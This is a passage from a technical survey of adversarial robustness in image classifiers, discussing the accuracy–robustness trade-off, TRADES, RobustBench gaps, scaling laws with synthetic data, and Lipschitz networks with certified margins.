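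These results weaken the argument from human vision. At a budget of 0.4, a person is not robust by the usual formula, because a skilled adversary can change the person's answer on most digits. Accuracy judged by people then conflicts with robustness under that formula, even though a network can score well on both when the dataset's labels are used. Suggala and colleagues' remedy, which counts only changes to an image that preserve the correct answer, suits this case.

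By the matching argument, the problem also arises at smaller budgets. If a digit and its altered copy are 0.3 apart and people label them differently, an adversary with a budget of 0.15 can turn both into the same image, so no classifier can be robust on both at that budget. How much this raises the lowest achievable robust error depends on how often such altered digits occur, and they hardly occur in MNIST.

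Attacks designed only to fool a network are much less likely to change what people see. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 people looked at MNIST digits and still recognised the great majority of the attacked ones. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), people accepted the network's new label for 22% of attacked ImageNet photographs, often because the picture did contain that object. The original label could still be correct for those photographs, so this figure does not measure how often an attack made it wrong. The scaling-law research in the next section includes a more direct trial with attacked CIFAR-10 images.

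For natural images, Tramèr and colleagues rely on examples from other researchers. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people, and changes of 32/255 can turn one class into another. On ImageNet, a pattern of 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. These changes are three to four times the usual budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. But if the altered pictures also count as correct examples of their new classes, accuracy and robustness begin to conflict at half those distances (12.5/255 for CIFAR-10 and 8/255 for ImageNet). The usual budgets are below these values too, but by a much smaller factor than the distances between images in the datasets suggest.

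## Does the gap close with better training, more data and larger models?

If a classifier can be both accurate and robust at the usual perturbation budgets, the gap in standard accuracy between robust and ordinary models should shrink as engineers improve their methods. If the data distribution makes the trade-off unavoidable, the gap should stop shrinking at some point, however much training data and computing power engineers use. To tell which is happening, we need a reliable measure of robust accuracy and a fair ordinary model for comparison.

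### How researchers measure robust accuracy

A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues list five CIFAR-10 defences whose robust accuracy fell to between 0% and 15% once other researchers found a better attack. These defences hid the gradient, which an attacker uses to raise the loss, but the networks' answers were still easy to change.

The problem persists. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) changed the training labels for a network that reads house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Its robust accuracy rose from 52.9% to 76.5% against projected gradient descent, but only from 35.2% to 42.0% against a stronger set of attacks.

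To make results comparable, most researchers now use AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and has no settings to tune for a particular model. A picture counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. The choice of attack affects measured robust accuracy even for sound defences. The best CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained with TRADES had a robust accuracy of 56.6% against 20 steps of projected gradient descent. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) includes a chart that shows TRADES at 53.1% against AutoAttack.

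RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy against AutoAttack. It also lists each model's standard accuracy, design and year, and whether its makers used extra training data. It does not include ordinary models, so readers cannot tell from it how much standard accuracy a robust model has lost.

### Which ordinary model to compare with

Bunzel added that comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench. The table shows the average gap in standard accuracy, in percentage points, between these models and each of three kinds of ordinary model.

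| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean standard accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to the same or a similar design | Gap to exactly the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

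The best ordinary model is the right comparison for someone choosing between available classifiers, but it is a poor baseline for measuring how much accuracy a model loses by being made robust, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs and may have been trained on huge additional image collections. Comparing models of the same design removes part of this difference.

For 94 models, however, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design and used a similar design instead. For CIFAR-100, Bunzel seems to have used a figure from the wrong dataset. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a standard accuracy of 75.13% and a stated gap of 20.21 points, which implies 95.34% for the ordinary network. Bunzel gives that figure for a WideResNet-40-8, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes. The gap would be only 5.6 points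 if measured against the 80.75% that a WideResNet-28-10 reaches on CIFAR-100. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high. The 14.0 points for exact matches is more reliable, although it covers only ten models.

A substitute can also make the gap look too small. The most robust model on the $\ell_2$ track has a standard accuracy of 95.51%, slightly above its substitute's 95.34%, but the substitute is a much smaller network.

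The cleanest test is to measure the same network before and after adversarial training. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, did this with ViT-B, an image transformer with 85 million parameters already trained on ImageNet. Its standard accuracy fell from 96.3% to 85.0% on CIFAR-10, from 86.1% to 64.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.9% to 58.8% on Tiny ImageNet. These losses are larger than the averages for exact matches, probably because Wang, Ding and Wang used only 40 passes through the data and a single graphics card. An engineer with similarly modest resources would see losses like these, but they are not the smallest achievable.

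The gap has narrowed over time, though not steadily. Bunzel averages the standard accuracy of the robust models published each year and compares it with the best ordinary accuracy up to that year:

| Year | CIFAR-10, mean robust model | Gap | ImageNet, mean robust model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 87.0% | 12.4 | 62.6% | 25.0 |
| 2020 | 84.6% | 14.9 | 60.3% | 30.0 |
| 2021 | 88.4% | 11.1 | – | – |
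| 2022 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 72.6% | 18.4 |
| 2023 | 93.2% | 6.3 | 75.9% | 15.1 |
| 2024 | 91.4% | 8.1 | 77.4% | 13.7 |

These averages don't account for how robust the models are, so the gap could have narrowed because researchers accepted less robustness. At the top of the leaderboard, however, both kinds of accuracy have improved. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% standard and 75.3% robust accuracy, both higher than any model from the early years achieved. Its standard accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, the most robust model has 78.8% standard and 62.1% robust accuracy, and the gap is 12.2 points. RobustBench's newest model dated from 2024 when Bunzel made the comparison, so these figures leave out any later progress.

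### How TRADES sets the balance

A robust model can be more accurate than another simply because its makers asked for less robustness. TRADES makes this choice explicit. It replaces the two parts of worst-case risk, standard risk and boundary error, with smooth quantities that a training program can lower:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

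The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The second is large when the network's output on that picture differs from its output on the altered copy. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Adversarial training instead has a single term that compares the output on the altered copy with the true label.

For two classes and a suitable loss, Zhang and colleagues prove that terms of this kind limit how far the worst-case risk exceeds the lowest possible standard risk. In their example with stripes as wide as the budget, the solution approaches the Bayes-optimal classifier as $1/\lambda$ approaches zero, and it approaches the classifier that always predicts "positive" as $1/\lambda$ grows.

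On CIFAR-10, with a small network called ResNet-18 and a budget of 0.031, the weight had these effects:

| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (20 steps of projected gradient descent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of standard accuracy. Between weights of 0.1 and 1, the network gains about four points of robust accuracy for each point of standard accuracy it loses. Between 3 and 5, it gains less than half a point. The Gaussian example with one large feature and 400 weak ones followed the same pattern. On MNIST, raising the weight over the same range increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered standard accuracy only from 99.4% to 99.2%.

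Standard accuracy also falls as the training budget grows. Lee and colleagues adversarially trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255, and its standard accuracy was 94.2%, 91.8% and 87.2% respectively. Bunzel reports 96.0% for the same architecture with standard training, so the losses are about 1.8, 4.2 and 8.8 points, or roughly one point per step. Tsipras and colleagues measured larger losses, which also roughly doubled when the budget doubled.

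Changing the weight or the budget moves a network along a curve of possible combinations of standard and robust accuracy. The gap closes only if the whole curve moves, so that a network becomes more accurate without becoming less robust. Using a larger network can move the curve. With a weight of 6, a WideResNet-34-10 reached 84.9% standard and 56.6% robust accuracy. The small network had about the same standard accuracy with a weight of 2, but its robust accuracy was eight points lower. A better objective can also help. On CIFAR-10, TRADES with a weight of 1 gave the WideResNet 88.6% standard and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

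### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

Engineers can combine a robust network with an ordinary one instead of training a single network to be both robust and accurate. In the simplest version, each network gives every class a probability, and the mixture averages these probabilities with weight $\alpha$ on the robust network and $1-\alpha$ on the ordinary one.

We can assume that the adversary controls the ordinary network completely. The worst it can do is make that network give a probability of 1 to a wrong class, which adds $1-\alpha$ to that class's average. The right class still wins if the robust network's margin $m$ (here a difference between probabilities) satisfies

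$$\alpha m > 1 - \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, a margin above 0.25 is enough. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the margin has to exceed 0.67.

The ordinary network usually classifies unaltered pictures correctly, and its output can change the mixture's answer where the robust network has a small margin. The mixture therefore works best if the robust network has a large margin when it is right, even under attack, and a small margin when it is wrong. A larger $\alpha$ protects more pictures from attack but leaves more of the robust network's mistakes uncorrected.

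MixedNUTS, a 2024 method by Bai and colleagues, combines the two networks nonlinearly and needs no further training. It has the highest standard accuracy of the 98 models in Bunzel's $\ell_\infty$ comparison on CIFAR-10, at 95.2%. That is 4.3 points below the best ordinary model and 1.6 points above the most robust model. A mixture is itself a classifier, so any floor that holds for all classifiers applies to it. Its high accuracy suggests that individual robust networks lose more standard accuracy than robustness requires.

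### Training methods of 2026

Several recent methods aim to raise both robust and standard accuracy in a single network. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) begins with training pictures close to the decision boundary, which a network classifies correctly but an adversary can make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual budget. Reducing the perturbation of these pictures during training hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction raised standard accuracy. Reducing the perturbation of all the other pictures instead made the network much less robust.

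Their method, RAAT, therefore uses smaller perturbations for pictures near the boundary. It also makes two randomly edited copies of each picture, attacks both and blends the results. It then trains the network to match its output on this blend to its outputs on the unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions. This is meant to let the network's internal response change gradually with the perturbation, as long as the final label stays the same.

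Lee and colleagues study hard pictures, the ones a network misclassifies most often during training. When they removed the 10,000 hardest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, but standard accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), keeps the hard pictures but makes their labels less certain. A very hard picture of a cat might count as 80% cat, with the other 20% spread over the remaining classes, so training pushes the network less strongly to memorise it.

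The table shows the results of adding each method to an existing one. The researchers tested RAAT with AutoAttack and DPLS with a related set of attacks.

| Added method | Existing method | Dataset | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT | ReBAT | CIFAR-10 | 82.1% → 82.8% | 50.7% → 51.7% |
| RAAT | ReBAT | CIFAR-100 | 56.1% → 56.9% | 27.6% → 28.1% |
| DPLS | Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 87.2% → 87.1% | 51.8% → 54.0% |
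| DPLS | TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 85.7% → 85.4% | 54.1% → 55.2% |
| DPLS | TRADES | CIFAR-100 | 60.8% → 63.3% | 28.1% → 29.7% |

Both methods improve the trade-off, but only a little. An ordinary ResNet-18, which closely resembles the network used with RAAT here, has a standard accuracy of 93.0% on CIFAR-10, so RAAT removed 0.7 points of a gap of about 11. DPLS made the largest gain on CIFAR-100, where it removed 2.5 points of a gap of about 20. On CIFAR-10, it mainly improved robustness. Wang, Ding and Wang mainly wanted to save memory and updated fewer than 5% of ViT-B's parameters. This slightly raised its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered its standard accuracy by another 2.5 points, and they acknowledge that the trade-off remains.

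Another experiment by Lee and colleagues says more about the cause of the trade-off. They trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 pictures, and others on only the 10,000 easiest:

| Training pictures | Ordinary training, standard accuracy | Adversarial training, standard accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

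An ordinary network learned almost as much from the hard pictures as from the easy ones, but an adversarially trained network learned hardly anything from them, and its robust accuracy was below the 10% expected from guessing. In a related test, a network trained on the 5,000 hardest pictures classified nearly all of them correctly under attack, while a network that had not seen them got almost none right, so the first network had evidently memorised them.

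Tsipras and colleagues would expect this result if hard pictures contain only weak cues that an adversary can reverse. But hard pictures may also contain robust cues that are too complicated to learn from 10,000 examples, as Raghunathan and colleagues would suspect. Repeating the test with many more hard pictures would help separate the two explanations.

### From unlabelled pictures to synthetic ones

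Soon after Schmidt and colleagues showed that robust learning can need far more examples than standard learning, researchers began looking for cheaper sources of data. Unlabeled images were an obvious choice, since the second term of TRADES compares two outputs of the network and does not use the label. Robust self-training, Raghunathan and colleagues' method, also uses unlabeled images.

From about 2021, researchers increasingly used synthetic images from generative models, which can produce as many as a project's budget allows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) note that some earlier CIFAR-10 projects used as many as 50 million synthetic images. They trained their own best network on 300 million.

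The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The first four figures come from Huang's chart of results without additional data.

| Advance | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, by Mądry and colleagues | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 53.1% |
| Editing training pictures to create more variety | 60.1% |
| Better network design, by Huang | 61.1% |
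| Large synthetic datasets, 2023 | 70.7% |
| Larger synthetic datasets and better-chosen network sizes, by Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.7% |
| MeanSparse, a step applied after training | 75.3% |

Better methods and designs added about 17 points before entries using synthetic pictures appeared in the table, and later advances added about 14. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that the best models were often very large networks that industrial laboratories trained at great expense, so part of the progress came from computing power.

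Standard accuracy, by contrast, stayed between 84.6% and 88.4% until 2022 in Bunzel's yearly averages for CIFAR-10, then jumped to 93.2% in 2023, when models trained on large synthetic datasets set new records. The timing suggests that better methods had mostly raised robust accuracy, while synthetic data raised both robust and standard accuracy. This inference is tentative because the averages mix very different models.

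Synthetic pictures also make it harder to separate the effect of more data from that of better training. The generators usually learn from CIFAR-10's own training pictures, so they add examples but no new photographs. If a generator that learned from those 50,000 photographs can produce pictures that train a much better robust classifier, earlier training methods had not used all the useful information in the photographs. One network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained only on synthetic pictures reached 93.3% standard and 71.7% robust accuracy.

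### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Comparing published models cannot separate the effects of data, network size and method, because researchers usually change several at once. Bartoldson and colleagues kept the method fixed, using TRADES with a weight of 5 to train WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generators of different quality.

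They then fitted formulas that predict a network's loss on attacked test pictures from its number of parameters $N$ and the number of training pictures $D$. The simplest has the form

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many pictures. Worse synthetic pictures raise both $B$ and $E$, so beyond a certain point quality matters more than quantity. The formula also predicted the loss well for two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues left out when fitting it.

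The fits showed that the previous record-holder was too large for its dataset. Using the same amount of computation as that network, Bartoldson and colleagues trained one less than a third as large on more images. It reached 93.1% standard accuracy and 71.6% robust accuracy, the latter about a percentage point higher than the previous record-holder's. Their largest network reached 93.7% and 73.7%.

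Further progress looks likely to require far more computation. The largest network used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. According to the fitted formula, reaching a robust accuracy of about 90% would take roughly $10^{30}$, about a billion times as many. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this computation would take 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. Even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images, the predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

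This ceiling is a large extrapolation. Bartoldson and colleagues studied one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could have a different ceiling. They emphasise this when they call for more efficient algorithms and designs. They also had to convert the predicted TRADES loss, which combines errors on unaltered and altered pictures, into an accuracy.

An upper bound on robust accuracy, like a lower bound on worst-case risk, does not by itself imply a trade-off with standard accuracy. In these experiments, the more robust of the two networks was also more accurate on unaltered images.

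### Can people recognise the attacked pictures?

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the ceiling exists because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. They showed three members of their own team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, the altered versions of the 2,629 test pictures that AutoAttack had used to fool their best network. The three people then classified the unaltered versions too.

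On average, the people correctly identified about 64% of the altered pictures, and GPT-4 about 44%. If people would also recognise all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The agreement is striking, but both numbers are rough. The human average counts pictures that nobody in the trial looked at as correctly identified, so it could be too high. The attack was also aimed at the network, so the trial doesn't show how people would do against an attack aimed at them. On the other hand, the attack did not cause all of their errors, because some CIFAR-10 pictures are hard to recognise even when unaltered. The people scored 25% lower on the altered pictures than on the unaltered ones, so they must have misread at least a tenth of the unaltered ones too.

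Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid only if at least two of the four participants, or one with high confidence, gave it its original label. By this rule, 727 pictures, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the participants made the same mistake, so the attack had apparently turned one recognisable object into another; the rest were unclear.

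In these results, changes of at most 8/255 sometimes misled people, which weakens the reassuring comparison at the end of the previous section, where the changes that misled people were 25/255 or more. The difference may be due to the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. A robust network probably relies on cues more like those that people use, so an attacker has to alter those cues to fool it.

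Invalid pictures account for only part of the network's failures. Without them, its robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, while the human average rises to 96.5%. People can still recognise the pictures behind the remaining 17-point gap, so a better classifier could get them right.

Later results have not tested the predicted ceiling. MeanSparse raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points for a network of the same design, with almost no change in standard accuracy. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that a tenfold increase in data lowered the success rate of attacks by about 3.2%, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by about 13.4%. Those attacks were alterations such as random noise, hidden image regions and changes of style. An adversary who searches for the worst permitted change is much harder to resist, so the rates may not apply to worst-case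 risk.

### What the trend means for the three explanations

On CIFAR-10, most of the original loss in standard accuracy was avoidable. Mądry and colleagues' early adversarially trained network had a standard accuracy of 87.3%, eight points below the 95.3% of an ordinary WideResNet. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network is only about two points below ordinary WideResNets, and its robust accuracy is almost 30 points higher than the early network's. Robust accuracy could not have risen so far while standard accuracy also rose if the loss had come entirely from brittle cues that no robust classifier could replace.

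Tsipras and colleagues could still be right about the remaining pictures. The experiment with hard examples fits their account, and so do the altered pictures that even people misread. But an altered picture that people misread lowers robust accuracy, not standard accuracy. It would force a robust model to misclassify unaltered pictures only if similar pictures also occurred naturally with a different label.

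The view of Raghunathan and colleagues has the most direct support, because the scaling experiments varied the amount of data while keeping the training method fixed. The larger gap on CIFAR-100 is also consistent with a shortage of data, since CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. This comparison is less decisive, because telling apart CIFAR-100's finer classes may also depend more on weak cues.

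Yang and colleagues expected better training methods to help, and those methods have greatly improved robustness. Their effect on standard accuracy is less clear. RAAT and DPLS recovered at most a few points, and MixedNUTS recovered more by adding a second network. The benefits of larger networks lend some support to Nakkiran's explanation that the models are too simple, but the record-holder of 2023 was too large for its data.

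The size of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 is uncertain, because the ordinary networks in these comparisons were not trained on the same synthetic images. An ordinary network might also become more accurate with 300 million extra examples, which would widen the gap again. Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for an ordinary WideResNet-94-16, the architecture the most robust models use. Training one on the same images would give the first like-for-like measurement of the gap at this scale.

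## Does a small Lipschitz constant cost accuracy?

The robustness penalty $\varepsilon L$ suggests controlling a network's Lipschitz constant $L$ directly, which adversarial training does not do. If engineers build a network with a small, known $L$, they can prove without running an attack that no permitted perturbation changes its answer. These Lipschitz networks have usually been less accurate than ordinary ones. The cause could be the limit on $L$, the need for a proof, or the shortage of data that also lowers the accuracy of other robust models.

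### The margin certificate

Let $F(x)$ be the list of a network's scores, one for each class, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the whole list in the $\ell_2$ norm. A perturbation $\delta$ then moves the list by a Euclidean distance of at most $L\|\delta\|$. To change the answer, the adversary has to close the gap between the chosen class and a rival. The most efficient way is to lower one score and raise the other by the same amount $a$. This moves the list by $\sqrt{2}\,a$ and shrinks the gap by $2a$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times as much. The margin $M$ therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|$, and the answer cannot change while

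$$\|\delta\| < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Once $L$ is known, a single run of the network gives $M$ and hence the proof.

The earlier scores of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.4 for "dog" give a margin of 0.6. If $L = 1$, the certified radius is 0.424, just enough to cover a budget of 108/255. If $L = 5$, the radius is 0.085, too small to cover 36/255, the smallest budget in common use for these networks.

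Multiplying every score by 10 raises the margin from 0.6 to 6, but it also raises $L$ from 1 to 10, so the radius stays at 0.424. Dividing every score by 10 doesn't change the radius either, so a small $L$ is useful only if the margin is large relative to it.

Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 on it, but an adversary can reduce that margin to zero by perturbing the image by about 0.07, so the network's $L$ must be at least 103. A network with $L = 1$ has a margin of only 0.34 on the same image, which gives a certified radius of 0.24.

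### Building a network with a known constant

The product of the layers' constants can greatly overstate a network's $L$, as the earlier two-layer example showed, because one layer's output rarely lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. For twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each, the product is about 3,300, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.002.

Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, avoid this problem. They stretch every direction by a factor of 1, so the product for the linear parts is exact. The common activation function ReLU can still shorten its input, because it replaces negative values with zero. Many Lipschitz networks instead sort pairs of values or take absolute values, both of which preserve length.

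Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the weights orthogonal, or at least to keep each layer's constant at 1 or below:

- **A penalty in training.** The loss includes a term that grows as the weight matrix $W$ departs from orthogonality, such as $\|W^\top W - I\|^2$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is simple, but the result is only nearly orthogonal, so the constant may not be exactly 1.
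- **A parameterisation of the weights.** The training program adjusts a free matrix $\theta$, and a formula turns it into a permitted weight matrix. One such formula is the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^\top$. For a two-by-two matrix, this always gives a rotation, and $\theta$ sets only the angle. The constant is right at every step, but the program has to evaluate the formula throughout training.
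- **Optimisation over orthogonal matrices.** The weights start out orthogonal, and each training step multiplies them by a small rotation chosen to lower the loss. They never leave the set of orthogonal matrices.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use the last method to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters. Computing each rotation exactly would be slow, so they approximate it with the first few terms of a series, which is accurate when the steps are small. Once per pass through the data, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

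LipNeXt also had to replace convolution, the usual way for an image network to combine neighbouring pixels. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel and uses orthogonal matrices for the mixing. Without the shifts, its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

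### Can these networks represent accurate classifiers?

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that a network with $L$ at most 1 can represent the complicated decision boundaries that hard tasks need. A classifier only has to give the right class the highest score, and dividing all of a network's scores by its $L$ does not change which one is highest. Every ordinary network with a finite $L$ therefore has a counterpart with constant 1 that gives the same answers, with the same accuracy and the same weaknesses. The common objection that such a network is too limited, they argue, confuses classification with regression, where a function with $L = 1$ cannot follow a target that rises with slope 3.

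For two classes, they also construct a suitable score directly. The score $f(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. As with Yang and colleagues' score for separated classes, the triangle inequality limits its steepness, so $L = 1$ however jagged the boundary is. They trained a network with Lipschitz constant 1 to reproduce this score for a snowflake-shaped, nearly fractal boundary.

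With a single score for two classes, the certified radius is $|f(x)|/L$, without the factor $\sqrt{2}$. For the distance score, this radius equals the distance to the boundary, so certified and true robust accuracy are equal. In principle, then, a two-class classifier can meet the limit on $L$ and certify its robustness without losing accuracy. In practice, a network has to learn the distance score from examples, because nobody knows the boundary of the best classifier.

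There is still a gap between these functions and the networks that engineers build. Networks with sorting activations can approximate any single score with Lipschitz constant 1, but Brau and colleagues note that the proof uses a different norm from the one in the certificate, and that the case of several scores is open. More reassuringly, Béthune and colleagues trained such a network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 pictures with random labels. This shows that the network can represent very complicated boundaries, but not that it has large margins or classifies new pictures well.

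The most useful test is still the architecture with constant 1 from *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. On CIFAR-10, it reached either 93.2% standard accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending on the training loss. The more accurate version came close to the roughly 94% of Prach and Lampert's ordinary network, but its certified robust accuracy at 36/255 was zero. The version with 61.7% certified robust accuracy had a standard accuracy of only 76.8%. Both versions had the same limit on $L$, so the limit cannot explain the 16-point difference in standard accuracy.

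### How the loss sets the balance

For two classes and a single score, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-\tau\,y f(x)}\big).$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature (some researchers use that name for $1/\tau$), and its default is 1. An ordinary network can compensate for any $\tau$ by enlarging its scores. Béthune and colleagues prove that an ordinary network's $L$ grows without limit as this loss is driven to zero on the training examples. A network with $L = 1$ cannot enlarge its scores this way, so the choice of $\tau$ matters a great deal.

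The slope of the loss at an input determines how strongly training pushes $y f(x)$ up there. The loss is $e^{0.3\tau}$ times as steep at a misclassified input with $y f(x) = -0.3$ as at a correctly classified one with $y f(x) = 0.3$. At $\tau = 1$ this ratio is 1.35, so training puts almost as much weight on enlarging an already positive margin as on correcting an error. At $\tau = 20$ the ratio is about 400, and training concentrates on the errors.

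A low temperature therefore favours large margins on typical inputs over fitting unusual ones. In an artificial example by Béthune and colleagues, each class had a large group with 90% of the inputs and a small group with 10%. Networks trained at a high $\tau$ fitted both groups, whereas those trained at a low $\tau$ treated the small groups as noise. Béthune and colleagues attribute part of Lipschitz networks' poor reputation to the default of $\tau = 1$. With well-chosen settings, one of their small networks reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *LipSSD* (2026) reports the same effect in object detection, where lowering $\tau$ made a detector more robust but less accurate on unaltered pictures.

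Many losses also subtract an offset from the correct class's score before comparing it with the others. The loss is then low only if the correct class's score exceeds the others by more than the offset. An offset of $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$ equals the margin needed to certify the budget $\varepsilon$. For $L = 1$ and a budget of 36/255, this offset is about 0.2.

The best temperature $\tau$ depends on the amount of data. Béthune and colleagues trained networks on between 2% and 100% of CIFAR-10's training images. At a low $\tau$, training and test accuracy were similar but soon stopped improving. A higher $\tau$ allowed greater accuracy but needed more images to close the gap between training and test accuracy. They also prove an upper bound on the number of examples needed to learn a classifier with a given margin. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, but it grows exponentially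 with the number of features, so it has no practical use for images.

### What happens when L varies

*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with fixed Lipschitz constants from 1 to 128. It measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and certified accuracy at 36/255 (about 0.14), so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

| $L$ | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack, budget 0.5 | Certified accuracy, budget 36/255 |
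|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

Rescaling the scores can turn any of these constants into 1, so the table is not evidence that a small $L$ in itself lowers accuracy. As Chiron and colleagues point out, changing $L$ under a fixed loss is the same as changing the temperature with $L$ fixed. The table therefore shows that training for larger margins relative to $L$ lowers accuracy. It also shows that the target margins can be too large, since the network with $L = 1$ is worse than the one with $L = 4$ by all three measures.

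Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST) chooses $L$ by calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the pictures for which it reports 80% confidence. After each pass through the data, the program lowers $L$ if the network is overconfident and raises it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, $L$ settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10. The resulting network had 86.6% standard accuracy and 34.5% certified accuracy. (A second table gives a certified accuracy of 25.8% for the same constant, which fits the trend above better.) Adding an offset of 3 to the loss raised certified accuracy to 63.1% and lowered standard accuracy to 76.9%.

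The calibrated $L$ also fell as the amount of data decreased, from 35 with 50,000 pictures to 13 with 5,000 and 5 with 1,000. With few examples, a network that changes its scores sharply between nearby pictures tends to be overconfident. Calibration is a sensible way to choose $L$, but Chiron and colleagues acknowledge that it does not maximise certified robustness.

### Certified accuracy at larger scale

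Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. All perturbation budgets are in the $\ell_2$ norm, and some networks were also trained on synthetic images.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic pictures | Standard accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
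| LiResNet | 83 million | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

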